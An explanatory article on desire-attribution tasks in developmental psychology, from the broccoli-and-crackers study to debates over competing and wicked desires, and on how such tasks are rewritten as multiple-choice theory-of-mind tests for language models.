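# How language models perform on developmental desire-attribution tasks

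## What are desire-attribution tasks, and what do children do on them?

Desire-attribution tasks are short tests in which someone works out what another person wants, or uses that want to predict what the person will do or feel. Developmental psychologists devised them for toddlers and preschoolers. Since about 2023, researchers have also given written versions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly to see whether a model can keep track of what one person wants when most people want something else. A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing what children had to do in the original tests and how well they did it.

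Desire-attribution tasks are part of research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and emotions, and to predict behaviour from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper that asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. It is a "theory" because people can't observe another person's mind directly and have to infer it from what they see, such as a face or a hand reaching for a biscuit. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count theory of mind among the most studied topics in developmental cognitive science.

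Ordinary explanations of behaviour combine beliefs and desires. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *“This way!”, “No! That way!”*, give the example of a man who carries an umbrella because he thinks it might rain and wants to stay dry. Neither the belief nor the desire alone would explain the umbrella. Now suppose a cat is on the mat. If Anna believes it is in its bed, she is mistaken, but if she wants it to be in its bed, her desire is only unfulfilled. Unlike a belief, a desire isn't mistaken when it doesn't match the facts, which may be why children find desires easier to ascribe.

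Children seem to understand desires before beliefs. In the standard false-belief task, a boy puts his cake in a cupboard and leaves, his mother moves the cake, and the child being tested has to say where the boy will look for it. Most children under about four name the place where the cake really is. Yet Wellman and Woolley showed in 1990 that children with an average age of two years and ten months already predict that a boy who wants something will look for it, and that he will be unhappy if he doesn't get it. Many two-year-olds who passed these questions failed comparable ones about beliefs. In everyday talk, children also use words like "want" from about 18 months, and from about 30 months they show that they know one person can want something that another does not.

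All of that evidence came from children who could follow a story or hold a conversation. To find out what younger children understand, researchers needed a test with almost no language.

### Broccoli and crackers

In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) recruited 180 children aged 14 and 18 months through a research institute in Berkeley, California, and excluded 21, mostly because they fussed or cried. Each remaining child sat across a table from the experimenter, usually in a high chair. A parent sat slightly behind the child with a magazine, to look unavailable if the child turned round for help.

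The session began with a game of give and take, to get the child used to handing things over. The experimenter then put out a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and gave the child 45 seconds to try them. As she expected, 93 per cent of the children preferred the crackers. She moved the bowls out of reach, tasted each food herself, and acted delighted or disgusted for about ten seconds per food. To show disgust, she said something like "Eww! Crackers! Eww!" She avoided "yummy" and "yucky" because only some of the children would have known those words. Finally, she held out her hand, palm up, midway between the bowls, moved the tray towards the child and asked, "Can you give me some?"

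She didn't indicate a bowl with her hand or her words, so a child who wanted to give her the right food had to remember how she had reacted a minute earlier.

For half of the children, the matched group, the experimenter loved the crackers and hated the broccoli, as nearly all the children did. For the other half, the mismatched group, she loved the broccoli. Comparing the groups rules out two easy ways of getting the answer right. A child who assumes that everybody likes what she likes will hand over crackers every time, which is right in the matched group but wrong in the mismatched one. A child who gives away whatever she does not want herself will show the reverse pattern. Only a child who goes by the experimenter's reactions should do well in both groups.

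| | 14-month-olds | 18-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the final sample | 81 | 78 |
| Never offered any food | 68% | 30% |
| Offered the food she liked, matched group | 72% (13 of 18) | 76% (22 of 29) |
| Offered the food she liked, mismatched group | 13% (1 of 8) | 69% (18 of 26) |

The pass rates in the lower rows exclude children who offered nothing. The 18-month-olds gave the experimenter the food she had enjoyed nearly as often when her taste differed from theirs as when it matched. The 14-month-olds who responded mostly gave her crackers, even when she had just shown disgust at them. About four in five of the older children did not yet produce a word for wanting, and producing one made no difference to their success.

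Repacholi and Gopnik offer two explanations for the younger infants' behavior. The infants may think desirability is a property of the food itself, or they may understand that people have internal desires but assume everyone's are the same as their own. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because infants would give crackers in either case.

### How much weight the result can bear

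The contrast between the two ages has become a textbook finding, but it is based on rather few children. Of the 42 younger infants who watched the experimenter enjoy broccoli, 34 gave her nothing. The claim that 14-month-olds are egocentric about food is based on the other eight, of whom seven offered crackers and one offered broccoli.

The refusals may also be informative. In the matched group, 54 per cent of the 14-month-olds did not respond, against 81 per cent in the mismatched group. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some infants did not respond because they were perturbed by an adult who liked broccoli. They also acknowledge that many 14-month-olds may not have wanted to share food with a stranger, or may not have understood an open hand that pointed at nothing. About a third of those who did respond held out food and then snatched it back.

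The evidence for 18-month-olds is stronger, though weaker than the usual summary implies. Repacholi and Gopnik split them at the median age of 18.27 months. In the mismatched group, half of the younger children chose wrongly, which is no better than guessing, compared with one of the twelve older children (8 per cent). So the evidence that toddlers can set aside their own taste comes mainly from a dozen children a little past eighteen months, typically from middle-class families.

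A correct offer may not show that a toddler understands another person's desires. The toddlers may only have remembered which food produced the happy face and hoped to see it again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that it was the disgusted face that made children laugh, and that the younger 18-month-olds should also have offered the right food if the task were that simple. The toddlers may also have thought the experimenter was only pretending to like broccoli, but she actually ate it, which pretending doesn't require. These replies are sensible, but they are arguments rather than further experiments. Repacholi and Gopnik themselves leave open the possibility that children learn about tastes in food before they learn about desires in general, and so have a "folk gastronomy" before they have a folk psychology.

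A more damaging objection came from Josef Perner and colleagues, and later writers have taken it up. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* says that an infant can pass by grasping an objective "person-object coupling", meaning that this woman and broccoli go together, without understanding that the woman and the infant see the same broccoli differently. The article also cites a more favorable result for 14-month-olds, from an experiment by Egyed and colleagues. When the adult's displays lacked ostensive cues, which are signals such as eye contact that mark a display as intended for the infant, 14-month-olds did keep track of which person liked which object and expected that person to act accordingly. The Berkeley experimenter had used exclamations to draw the children's attention to her face, so a 14-month-old could easily have taken her display as a lesson about broccoli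 rather than as information about what she liked.

Other researchers have built on the 1997 results without retesting them. *The Child as Econometrician* fits a formal model of preference learning to the published percentages. The model makes the original explanation more precise, with conflicting desires giving the child evidence that people's preferences vary. It uses data from the same children, so it does not add to the group of eight infants. *Learning to reason about desires* takes the shift between 14 and 18 months as given and describes training experiments meant to find out what evidence might bring it about earlier. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), who study how infants understand helping, are less certain about the whole period. They see two bodies of evidence that suggest conflicting accounts of how children come to understand preference and desire.

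Sometime in the second half of their second year, many toddlers start to act on what a particular adult has shown she likes, even when they would choose something else for themselves. The food-request task does not show whether they think of her as wanting it in the full sense.

### The snack question

For children who can talk, the usual diverse-desires task (one in which another person likes something different from what the test-taker likes) is much quicker. Henry Wellman and David Liu included it in the theory-of-mind scale they published in 2004. The experimenter shows the child two snacks and asks which one the child likes better. She then introduces a character, says that the character likes the other snack, and asks which one the character will choose.

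This task resembles the broccoli study but is given in words, and it requires something different of the child. Repacholi and Gopnik's toddlers had to infer the adult's preference from her face and voice. Here the experimenter states the preference and, a few seconds later, asks a question whose answer follows directly from it. The child has to remember the statement and avoid answering with their own favourite. Avoiding that answer is demanding for a three-year-old, but it is unclear how demanding it is for a language model, which has no favourite snack.

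Researchers still use the format, sometimes with additions. *Language as a Window to the Mind*, a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing children and the way their parents talk about mental states, includes two such stories, one with ice cream and a tomato and one with cake and a carrot. In each, the child picks a favourite and then hears that a boy dislikes it and likes the other food. The experimenter asks which food the boy will pick, then asks two control questions about whether he likes the first food and whether he likes the second. The child passes only by getting all three right. A child who guesses would pass the basic version half the time, but would get three independent guesses right only one time in eight. Because the boy's taste is always the reverse of the child's, a child can still get a perfect score by simply reversing her own preferences.

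Wellman and Liu's larger purpose was to find out in what order children acquire the different parts of a theory of mind. Studies with hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe have produced a consistent sequence, from easiest to hardest:

1. Diverse desires: two people can want different things.
2. Diverse beliefs: two people can think different things about the same situation.
3. Knowledge access: someone who has not seen inside a box does not know what it contains.
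4. False belief: someone can be sure of a thing that is untrue.
5. Hidden emotion: someone can feel one way and show another.

Psychologists have since used the scale with deaf and autistic children, many of whom reach these steps considerably later. The order also varies somewhat between countries. Children in China, for instance, may recognize that other people hold different opinions later than children in the United States do. Diverse desires is still the easiest item, so a child who fails it probably has trouble with most of the later ones, but passing it is only weak evidence of how far up the scale the child can go.

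### Wants that clash, and the feelings that follow

In a competing-desires task, unlike in the snack question, two people want outcomes that cannot both happen. Rakoczy and colleagues acted out stories with toy figures. In one story, two children in the same boat quarrel over which side of a lake it should go to. The boat goes one way, and the experimenter asks where each child had wanted it to go. The three-year-olds in that study were fairly good at saying who wanted what, although *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* (2018) describes considerable variation across earlier studies of such conflicts.

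In a desire-emotion task, the experimenter tells the child what somebody wants, lets it happen or not happen, and asks whether the person is happy or sad. This reverses the inference in the broccoli study, where the toddler sees a feeling and has to infer a want. Three-year-olds can generally do desire-emotion tasks, and Rakoczy and colleagues point out that they can do so before they can say when somebody will be surprised, which depends on what the person believed beforehand.

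### ATOMS and its four desire abilities

In 2020 Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed the research on theory of mind in children from birth to five and sorted the abilities that the tests measure into seven categories: beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication such as irony and white lies. Several groups that build tests for language models now use this classification, called Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS), to describe what their tests cover.

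The desire category contains four abilities. Sarıtaş and colleagues match each of them to a study with children; the illustrations here are simplified.

- **Discrepant desires.** Different people can want different things. The broccoli study is the standard reference.
- **Multiple desires.** One person can have several desires at once, like a boy who wants to go swimming and also wants to stay with his grandmother.
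- **Desires' influence on actions and emotions.** What somebody wants affects what she does, and how she feels about the way things turn out.
- **Desire-action contradiction.** People sometimes act against a desire they have stated, and the child has to explain why. A girl says that she wants to swim and then stays out of the pool. Perhaps the water is cold.

The desire-action item is harder than the others because a good explanation usually has to include something besides the desire, such as a belief, a fear or a stronger wish. Repacholi and Gopnik note that children only begin to understand how beliefs mediate between desires and actions at around age three or four.

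The categories are loosely defined, which matters when comparing scores across tests. Sarıtaş and colleagues describe discrepant desires as "conflicting" and cite the broccoli study, although in that study both desires could have been satisfied, with broccoli for the experimenter and crackers for the child. A test described as covering discrepant desires may therefore contain questions about different snack preferences but none about competing desires. A question about how a girl feels when she does not get the present she wanted could also fall under either desires or emotions in ATOMS.

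The items on actions and feelings don't have to include a character with unusual tastes. If the characters want things most people like, such as cake or a day at the beach, a child or a model could get most of the items right by relying only on what people generally like.

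## What separates a desirable thing from a desired one, and which tasks can tell?

You can predict what someone will choose without thinking about what she wants. Suppose only a slice of chocolate cake and a pickled herring are left when Ines reaches the buffet.

An observer who knew nothing about Ines would probably guess that she would choose the cake, since most people prefer cake to herring. That guess is based on generic desirability, which is how good most people consider an option, regardless of who is choosing.

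An observer who knew Ines a little better might guess the herring, because it is good for her. This guess relies on agent-relative desirability, or how good an option is for a particular person. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, compare it to how rotten meat is good for hyenas but not for humans. Judging it requires information about Ines, but not necessarily about her mind, just as a gardener can know that shade is good for ferns without supposing that ferns want anything.

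The remaining method is to consider Ines's subjective desire, meaning what she herself wants. Only this method makes sense of her wanting the cake even though it will make her ill, or wanting the herring so that her brother can't have it.

These methods usually all give the same answer, so a correct prediction doesn't show which one the observer used. Developmental psychologists have argued since the 1990s about when children begin to understand subjective desire, and in the process have devised tasks on which the methods give different answers.

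### Explaining action without minds

Josef Perner, who raised the "person-object coupling" objection to the broccoli study, and the philosopher Johannes Roessler think that children under about four rely on agent-relative desirability. Suppose a woman opens a window. An adult might say that she wanted more oxygen in the room and thought an open window would let some in. On Perner and Roessler's account, as Schünemann and colleagues report it, a three-year-old explains the same action by citing facts that count in its favour: the room needed more oxygen, and open windows let oxygen in. This kind of explanation, called teleology, refers to a worthwhile end and a means of reaching it, but not to the woman's mental states.

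A child who uses teleology can predict that someone will take the means to a good end, stop once she has reached it, and be pleased if she gets there and sad if she doesn't. These predictions cover most of the classic evidence that two-year-olds understand desire. In *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning*, Steglich-Petersen and Michael report that 85 per cent of Wellman and Woolley's two-year-olds got all three stories right when a character wanted something different from the child, such as a rabbit where the child would rather find a dog. The figure was 45 per cent when the character shared the child's desire but held a different belief. A defender of teleology can accept this large gap, because finding the rabbit is the good outcome for the character even though finding the dog is the good outcome for the child.

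The same goes for the broccoli study and the snack question. Rakoczy and colleagues, who disagree with Perner, explain his argument that it is good for the adult to eat broccoli and bad for the child to eat it. In his view, these are two separate situations, so nobody has to evaluate a single situation in two ways.

*Executive function and the development of belief–desire psychology* (Rakoczy, 2010) sets out, in an appendix, Perner's formal test for when a child must consider perspectives to describe a situation. The test joins the contents of two attitudes, *p* and *q*, with "and". If the result is consistent, the child can describe the whole situation without mentioning anyone's perspective. If it is inconsistent, she faces what Perner calls a perspective problem and has to say whose view each content belongs to. For example, when two people look from opposite ends of a room, one sees a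 vase in front of a lamp and the other sees it behind the lamp. "In front of and behind" makes no sense until one adds "from here" and "from there".

A child who explains actions only by what is good about them can understand some differences in desire, because it can be good both that she eats broccoli and that I eat crackers. The child has trouble when Susi and Tom share a boat and Susi wants to go to the tree while Tom wants to go to the house, because it can't be good both that the boat goes to the tree and that it goes to the house instead. The child also can't understand why Tom would want somebody's painting torn up, since tearing it up is bad. False beliefs raise the same problem, because the cake is in one place in reality and in another according to the boy. So on Perner's view, children need the same ability to understand false beliefs, competing desires and bad desires, and they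 acquire it at around four.

The obvious way to avoid the contradiction is to add "for Susi" and "for Tom", since going to the tree can be good for Susi while going to the house is good for Tom. Whether this helps depends on what makes the tree good for Susi. Broccoli might suit an adult's palate or stomach whatever she wants at that moment. But in the boat story, the tree is good for Susi only because she wants to go there, so a child who calls it good for her has arguably already noticed what she wants. Perner and Roessler themselves later decided that the boat story was too easy a test, for a related reason discussed below.

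### Why desires might come first

Perner's position, known as the symmetry view, is that children come to understand subjective desires and false beliefs at the same time. The asymmetry view is that they understand subjective desires first, and its defenders offer several reasons why.

One reason is how people talk. Rakoczy and colleagues note that we say "She bought this lawn-mower because it mows well", not "because she thinks it mows well". We mention a belief only when there is some doubt about it. Small children also quarrel constantly about what should happen but hardly ever about what is true, so they get far more practice with conflicting desires than with conflicting beliefs.

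Another reason is that a belief can be mistaken, while a desire can only go unfulfilled. Truth is the default for beliefs, so a child who ascribes a false belief has to hold back the true answer that first comes to mind. Desires have no comparable default. Steglich-Petersen and Michael's own argument is that a child with only a concept of desire could do much of what people use the two concepts for, whereas a child with only a concept of belief could do very little.

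If Perner is right, children who fail the false-belief task should also fail tasks about competing and bad desires, and a child's scores on the two kinds of task should rise together. If the asymmetry view is right, many three-year-olds should fail the false-belief task but pass the desire tasks.

Both sides mostly accept the spoken false-belief task as the standard test of whether children understand beliefs, though it is open to dispute. Steglich-Petersen and Michael describe a 1994 study by Clements and Perner of children between 35 months and four and a half years. When the character came back, 90 per cent of the children looked first at the place where he wrongly believed the object was, but only 45 per cent named that place when asked. If looking counts as understanding, children understand beliefs earlier than anyone had assumed, and Rakoczy and colleagues concede that a version of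 the symmetry view could then hold for younger children.

### Fat Cat and the shared boat

The first evidence favoured symmetry between desire and belief. In 1995 Chris Moore and colleagues had three-year-olds play against a puppet called Fat Cat. Each player had to finish a jigsaw puzzle using pieces from a red box or a blue box, and a card drawn from a stack decided which box both players could use. The child and the puppet needed the same colour at first and different colours later, when the experimenter asked which colour Fat Cat wanted now. Many of the children named the colour they wanted themselves, and as a group they did as badly as on a false-belief task.

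According to *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict*, only 7 of the 20 children passed both test questions. But one question asked the children which colour they themselves had wanted on the previous round, so the figure doesn't cleanly measure how well they understood Fat Cat.

The shared boat comes from a 1991 project report by L. Lichtermann at the University of Sussex. Three- and four-year-olds heard about two characters in one boat or two at a river junction, where one wanted to go left and the other right. After the river carried them off, the experimenter asked who was happy and then whether the other one was happy too. Children answered the first question well in both versions. They did much worse on the second when the characters shared a boat, about as badly as on false-belief tasks, and their scores on that question and on false belief correlated.

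In 2005, Perner, Zauner and Sprung drew on both studies to argue that three-year-olds have only a notion of objective desirability. They also cited Daxeder and Feichtinger's replication of the Fat Cat game, which added a condition with a separate stack of cards for each player. The players still wanted different colours, but both could get their way, and children did better.

Rakoczy and colleagues objected to both studies. To work out what Fat Cat wants, a child has to see which piece he lacks, remember which box holds it and infer which card would open that box, all while wanting a different card herself. Using separate stacks addresses part of this problem, since it requires the same chain of inferences, but it doesn't rule out that the child's own wish for the same card gets in her way, which is how Moore and colleagues had explained their result.

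In the boat task, the disappointed traveller might have been happy to be travelling with a friend, and nobody knows what children would have said if the experimenter had first asked who was sad. Lichtermann's report is also an unpublished manuscript, and later descriptions of it conflict. Rakoczy and colleagues write that in both versions the river took the two characters to the same side, so one of them was always disappointed. Steglich-Petersen and Michael write that the correct answer to the follow-up question was "yes" with two boats and "no" with one. If so, a child who said yes to everything would have produced the reported result.

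### Boats and stickers again

Rakoczy and colleagues therefore repeated the boat story with 24 children aged between three and three and a half. This time the characters stated their own desires ("The boat should go to the tree." "No! The boat should go to the house."), and the experimenter asked about their feelings as well as their desires. Children scored only if they were right about both characters, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. They got both desires right on more than 80 per cent of stories and both emotions right on about half, while almost all of them failed the false-belief task. They did equally well on the desire questions whether the story had one boat or two. On the emotion questions they did better with one boat, the opposite of Lichtermann's finding.

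A child could pass the desire questions by simply repeating what she heard, though. Susi says "tree", and a moment later the experimenter asks where Susi wanted to go. Rakoczy and colleagues reply that children of this age fail false-belief tasks even when someone has just told them what the character believes and they need only repeat it. But in those tasks the child also knows the true answer, which competes with the words she heard. The desire questions have no competing true answer, so failure on the belief tasks doesn't show that repetition would fail for desires.

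The second experiment deals with the problem better. The 32 three-year-olds had a sticker book with room for one sticker at a time, and a machine that dropped a marble to the left or right to decide which of two stickers went in. The players said which sticker they wanted, but the experimenter asked where each wanted the marble to roll, so the child had to work out the answer instead of repeating what the players had said. Eighteen children got both answers right when playing against a puppet and 19 did when watching two toy figures, while 10 passed the false-belief task. This gap is narrower than in the boat story, and part of it may reflect attention or memory. Among the 20 children who answered the false-belief control questions at the first attempt, 13 passed the desire questions and 9 passed the false-belief task, which is not a significant difference.

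*Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* raises a subtler objection to the boat scenario. Even after the boat reaches the tree, Tom may still get to the house later, so his desire need not conflict with what has happened. The paper's first experiment avoids this problem by using sentences about the present moment, such as one in which a mother wants her daughter to be sitting in the grocery cart right now. A puppet who often gets things wrong said the sentences, and 44 three-year-olds judged whether he was right. The truth of the sentence strongly affected their answers, but whether the desire conflicted with reality had no clear effect of its own.

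In the second experiment, 43 children played a card game in which some colours let the child stamp a sheet of paper and others let the puppet stamp it. The children could say what the puppet wanted even when they wanted the opposite. The experimenters had first dropped ten children who couldn't learn the rules, and those who stayed averaged three years and eight months, so the sample may have been unusually capable. Neither experiment included a false-belief task, so the results show competence at three but don't show that the same children lacked an understanding of belief.

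### Do the scores go together?

For that comparison, Rakoczy gave the sticker game and three false-belief questions to 80 children between 37 and 61 months old. They got both players' desires right 70 per cent of the time, both players' emotions 45 per cent, and the false-belief questions 28 per cent. He considers this the clearest evidence against symmetry up to then.

The emotion score combines very different results for wins and losses. Of 76 children, 57 answered correctly for both players when the child won, but only 13 did when the child lost. Most of the others said after losing that they and the puppet were both happy. Some explained that they were happy because the puppet was, and others may have been disappointed but unwilling to say so. These answers count as errors, but they are poor evidence that a child doesn't understand desire.

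Fizke, Barthel and colleagues (2014), in *Executive function plays a role in coordinating different perspectives*, used the same game with 45 somewhat older children, aged 40 to 55 months. Averaged over desire and emotion questions, the children scored 85 per cent as players and 92 per cent as onlookers. The gap between these scores and their scores on belief questions depends on the belief task. They scored 79 per cent on a standard task about a chocolate box with a pen inside, but 28 and 9 per cent on two tasks which involved searching for a hidden puzzle piece, though only 16 children gave usable data. Since the same group of children can show a gap of a few points or of eighty, it is safer to claim that desires are easier than beliefs than to claim how much easier.

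In both studies, children who did well with competing desires also tended to do well with false beliefs, as the symmetry view requires. In Rakoczy's larger group, the correlation between the desire questions and the false-belief questions was 0.40, which fell to 0.23 after he controlled for age. In a second group, of 54 children, the correlation between performance on false-belief questions and on games in which the child herself played was still 0.40 after he controlled for age and vocabulary.

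Rakoczy and Fizke's group suspect that self-control has something to do with it. They also had the children play a game in which a nice puppet and a nasty puppet give commands and the child must obey only the nice one. Children who could ignore the nasty puppet did better on both false beliefs and competing desires. Rakoczy concludes that holding back a first response helps whenever a child has to coordinate two perspectives, whether they are beliefs or desires. He therefore accepts Perner's view that competing desires and false beliefs are problems of the same form, but rejects his claim that children solve them at the same age.

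### Wanting to win

By then the symmetry side had changed the test. Priewasser, Roessler and Perner argued in 2013 that a child can get through the boat story one character at a time. She can work out where Susi wants to go, forget about Susi, and then work out where Tom wants to go, without ever thinking about the two desires together.

We can state this more precisely with payoffs, writing (1;0) when the first player gets something and the second gets nothing. The travellers in the boat choose between (1;0) and (0;1), and each can tell which she prefers by looking at her own payoff. In a race, the first player may have to choose between (1;0) and (1;1). Her own payoff is the same in both, so she has a reason to prefer (1;0) only if she wants to beat the other player, who also wants to win.

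Priewasser and colleagues had groups of three children race to fill a stand with beads. On each turn, a child could take a bead from a common pot or poach one from a rival, and either way she gained one bead. The children who poached tended to pass false-belief tasks, as the symmetry view predicts. But a three-year-old may understand what her rival wants and still not poach because she thinks it's rude.

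In *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?*, Proft, Hoss and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish what children understand about desires from how politely they behave. They tested 81 three-year-olds, each of whom raced a puppet across a painted river to win a sticker, using wooden blocks as stepping stones. For half of the children, each spin of a wheel gave a block to either the child or the puppet, while for the rest it gave a block to either the child alone or both players. On some rounds the experimenter asked which side each player wanted the arrow to point to, and on others the child chose the side.

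The most important answers came from the 60 children who did not reliably pass the false-belief task. Proft and colleagues counted a round as correct only if the child was right about both players, so guessing would give 25 per cent. These children were right on 56 per cent of rounds when only one player could get a block and on about 40 per cent in the competitive version, both better than chance. When they chose a side themselves, they favoured their own interests in the first version but not in the competitive one, where they were as likely to let Sticky have a block too. None of the desire measures correlated with false-belief performance once the researchers controlled for age.

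A supporter of symmetry could point out that 40 per cent is far from mastery and that the competitive version was harder, as Perner would expect. Proft and colleagues reply that the competitive version has more blocks to keep track of, that even two-year-olds like to share when they lose nothing by it, and that a child who let Sticky have a block in the first round could still win in the second. The scoring also supports them. Sticky gets a block on only one of the two sides, so a child can tell what he wants without thinking about competition. She needs to think about it only when she says what she wants herself, and a child who sincerely didn't mind Sticky getting a block would be scored as wrong about her own desire. The study is good evidence that many three-year-olds aren't fiercely competitive, but weaker evidence about whether they understand subjective desire. Proft and colleagues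 themselves leave open whether competition is the right test.

### Wanting something bad

Both sides agree on how to explain desires for bad things, which the literature calls wicked desires. If someone wants to push a child off a swing, we can explain why he does it by recognizing that it looks good to him, but not by looking for something good in the act itself.

Nicola Yuill and colleagues studied such cases in 1984 and 1996 by asking children how the wrongdoer feels once he has succeeded. Children under four typically said he feels bad. From about four, children said he feels happy because he got what he wanted, and from around ten, they said he has mixed feelings, including some remorse. The change at four fits the symmetry view well.

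Schünemann and colleagues object, though, that answering the question takes more than identifying the desire. A child must also infer a feeling from the desire and keep the wrongdoer's pleasure separate from the victim's pain. It also isn't clear that "happy" is the right answer, since ten-year-olds move away from it. And two abilities appearing at about the same age does not show that they are one ability.

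They therefore used a puppet theatre to ask 61 German children, aged 31 to 58 months, about the desire itself. A frog leaves behind a box of things he has made. A boy called Tom says in a friendly voice what a monkey should do with one of them, such as hang a necklace on its stand in a neutral story or tear up a painting in a wicked one. The monkey does something else, such as putting the painting on a shelf, but Tom is behind a screen and can't see this. The experimenter then asks what Tom wanted the monkey to do. Each child got two neutral stories, two wicked stories and two false-belief tasks.

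Of the 31 younger children, aged up to about three years and five months, 21 passed the wicked stories and only 6 passed the false-belief tasks. Sixteen passed the wicked stories but failed false belief, and one did the opposite. Of the 30 older children, 22 passed false belief, so this group did as well on it as on the desire stories. Across the whole group, performance on the wicked stories was not reliably related to performance on false belief. A strong relation should have shown up if there was one, because this sample, unlike Proft's, covered more than two years in age and split almost evenly between children who passed false belief and children who failed it.

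The younger children found the neutral stories harder than the wicked ones, and only 14 of the 30 with usable answers passed. On the symmetry view the neutral stories should have been easier, because a child can see some good in hanging up a necklace. Schünemann and colleagues say that the difference may be chance, or that a threat to somebody's painting may hold a child's attention better. If attention is the explanation, the task depends partly on how well a child remembers a striking sentence, which again raises the worry about parroting. Tom says that the monkey should tear the painting, so a child can give the right answer by repeating him. The researchers also ran a pilot version with beliefs in place of desires, and scores on it correlated with scores on the ordinary false-belief task. That shows the format can measure an understanding of belief, but not that a child needs to understand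 desire in order to repeat what Tom said.

Overall, the evidence favours the asymmetry view. In several tasks with different weaknesses, children understand competing or wicked desires before false beliefs, while the older results against the view come from tasks that required much else besides understanding desires. The evidence is less varied than the number of papers suggests, since Rakoczy is an author of five of them.

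The tasks can also distinguish between methods of answering, whoever takes the test. The table shows whether using a single method throughout would give the right answer.

| Task | Generic desirability | Agent-relative desirability | Subjective desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack question, character likes the popular snack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snack question or broccoli study, unusual taste | No | Yes | Yes |
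| Two people in one boat want to go different ways | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Race in which the player gains the same either way | No | No, it gives her no reason to shut out her rival | Yes |
| Tom wants a painting torn up | No | No, unless "good for Tom" just means that he wants it | Yes |

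## How is a task for toddlers turned into a test for a language model?

Most tests for language models consist of written questions, so a researcher who wants to give a model the broccoli study has to write it as a question. Here is an invented version: "Lena tries a cracker and some raw broccoli. She hates the cracker and loves the broccoli. Which does she want more of: crackers, broccoli, apple or cheese?"

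The usual format is a short story followed by a question with four options. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) are large sets of theory-of-mind questions adapted from psychology. *CogToM* uses this format throughout, while *ToMBench* also includes yes-or-no questions. Sarıtaş and colleagues list other formats, including sentence completion and free answers, but a program can mark a multiple-choice answer without interpreting it.

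### What the page leaves out

The Berkeley toddlers had to work out from a woman's face and voice which food she liked, but the writer of Lena's story states the preference with the word "hates". Replacing "hates" with "wrinkles her nose at" would make the question slightly harder, but the writer would still have picked out the one movement that matters. Chen and colleagues left out the perception category of ATOMS because it depends on visual cues. Tong and colleagues turned some visual tasks into text and acknowledge that this reduced ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles the situations it stands for.

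In *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) argue that written stories leave out much more than faces. The stories reduce events to summaries such as "Sally entered the kitchen", without the route she took or where things stood. An observer in the room could have used those details to work out what she wanted.

The toddlers also had to remember the woman's reactions for about a minute and understand what an open hand meant. A model has the whole story in its input, and the question is explicit. The toddlers had to act on what they worked out by handing over food, and many did nothing. A model only has to choose one of four options, and it nearly always does. That makes scores easier to compare, but a single answer doesn't show whether the model was guessing.

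The child's own wish for a cracker is the most important thing lost when the task is adapted for a language model. A model has no favourite food, so the conflict between desires has to come from another source.

One option is to assign the model a role by starting the prompt with "You love crackers and can't stand broccoli". This restores the wording of the conflict but probably not much else. The model has to keep track of which preference belongs to "you" and which to the other person, but nothing in the test makes it want the crackers.

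The other option is to rely on generic desirability. A model has presumably learned from its training text that more people enjoy crackers than raw broccoli, so it may favour crackers before it reads anything about Lena. This is closer to the child's situation, because the bias towards the wrong answer comes from outside the story. The match is only partial, because nearly all the toddlers wanted the crackers themselves, while a written version relies only on what most people like.

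Some adaptations keep less of the original task. Chen and colleagues cite the broccoli study as the source for their questions on discrepant desires. In their example, Li Hua goes hiking or camping every weekend, while Wang Fang, a librarian, likes to spend hers reading in a quiet library. He invites her out, and the model has to choose whether he plans to spend the weekend with her hiking, at the library, at a sports park or skiing. Neither taste is unusual, so what people generally like hardly matters. And because the two are going together, their wishes compete. A reader could defend hiking, since Li Hua is making the plan, or the library, since a considerate host thinks of his guest. The answer depends on assumptions about invitations as well as on what each person likes.

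The extra options can also make a test look harder to pass by guessing than it is. Lena's story never mentions apple or cheese, so a model that picks one of the foods in the story will be right half the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among all four options. Models may also favour an option because of its letter or position, so Tong and colleagues ask each question five times with the options in different orders.

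Finally, a language model, unlike a toddler, may have read about the experiment. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally-Anne test, a well-known false-belief task about a hidden marble. Both models produced something very close to the original, so the researchers wrote their own questions from scratch. The broccoli study is also famous, and a question that keeps the broccoli and the crackers may be easy for a model that has read about it. Changing the foods is a simple way to reduce this risk.

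### How much the person counts

Suppose a model starts with a leaning towards crackers and then reads that Lena prefers broccoli. A simple formula shows how the two might combine. Give each option *o* a score:

score(*o*) = *g*(*o*) + *w* · *d*(*o*)

Here *g* is the option's generic desirability, *d* is how far this person's liking for it differs from the general view, and *w* is how much weight the model gives to the person. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of them all.

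Let *g* be 2 for crackers and 0 for broccoli, and let *d* be 3 for whichever food the person likes and 0 for the other. These numbers are made up to show the pattern. If Lena likes broccoli and *w* is 1, crackers score 2 and broccoli scores 3. Since *e*² is about 7.4 and *e*³ about 20.1, the model picks broccoli with probability 20.1 / 27.5, or 73 per cent. The table gives the share of correct answers for several weights. On congruent items the person likes crackers, as most people do, and on incongruent items the person likes broccoli.

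| Weight on the person (*w*) | Congruent items | Incongruent items | Average, equal numbers of each | Average, nine in ten congruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 38% | 67% | 91% |
| 1 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 98% | 99% | nearly 100% |

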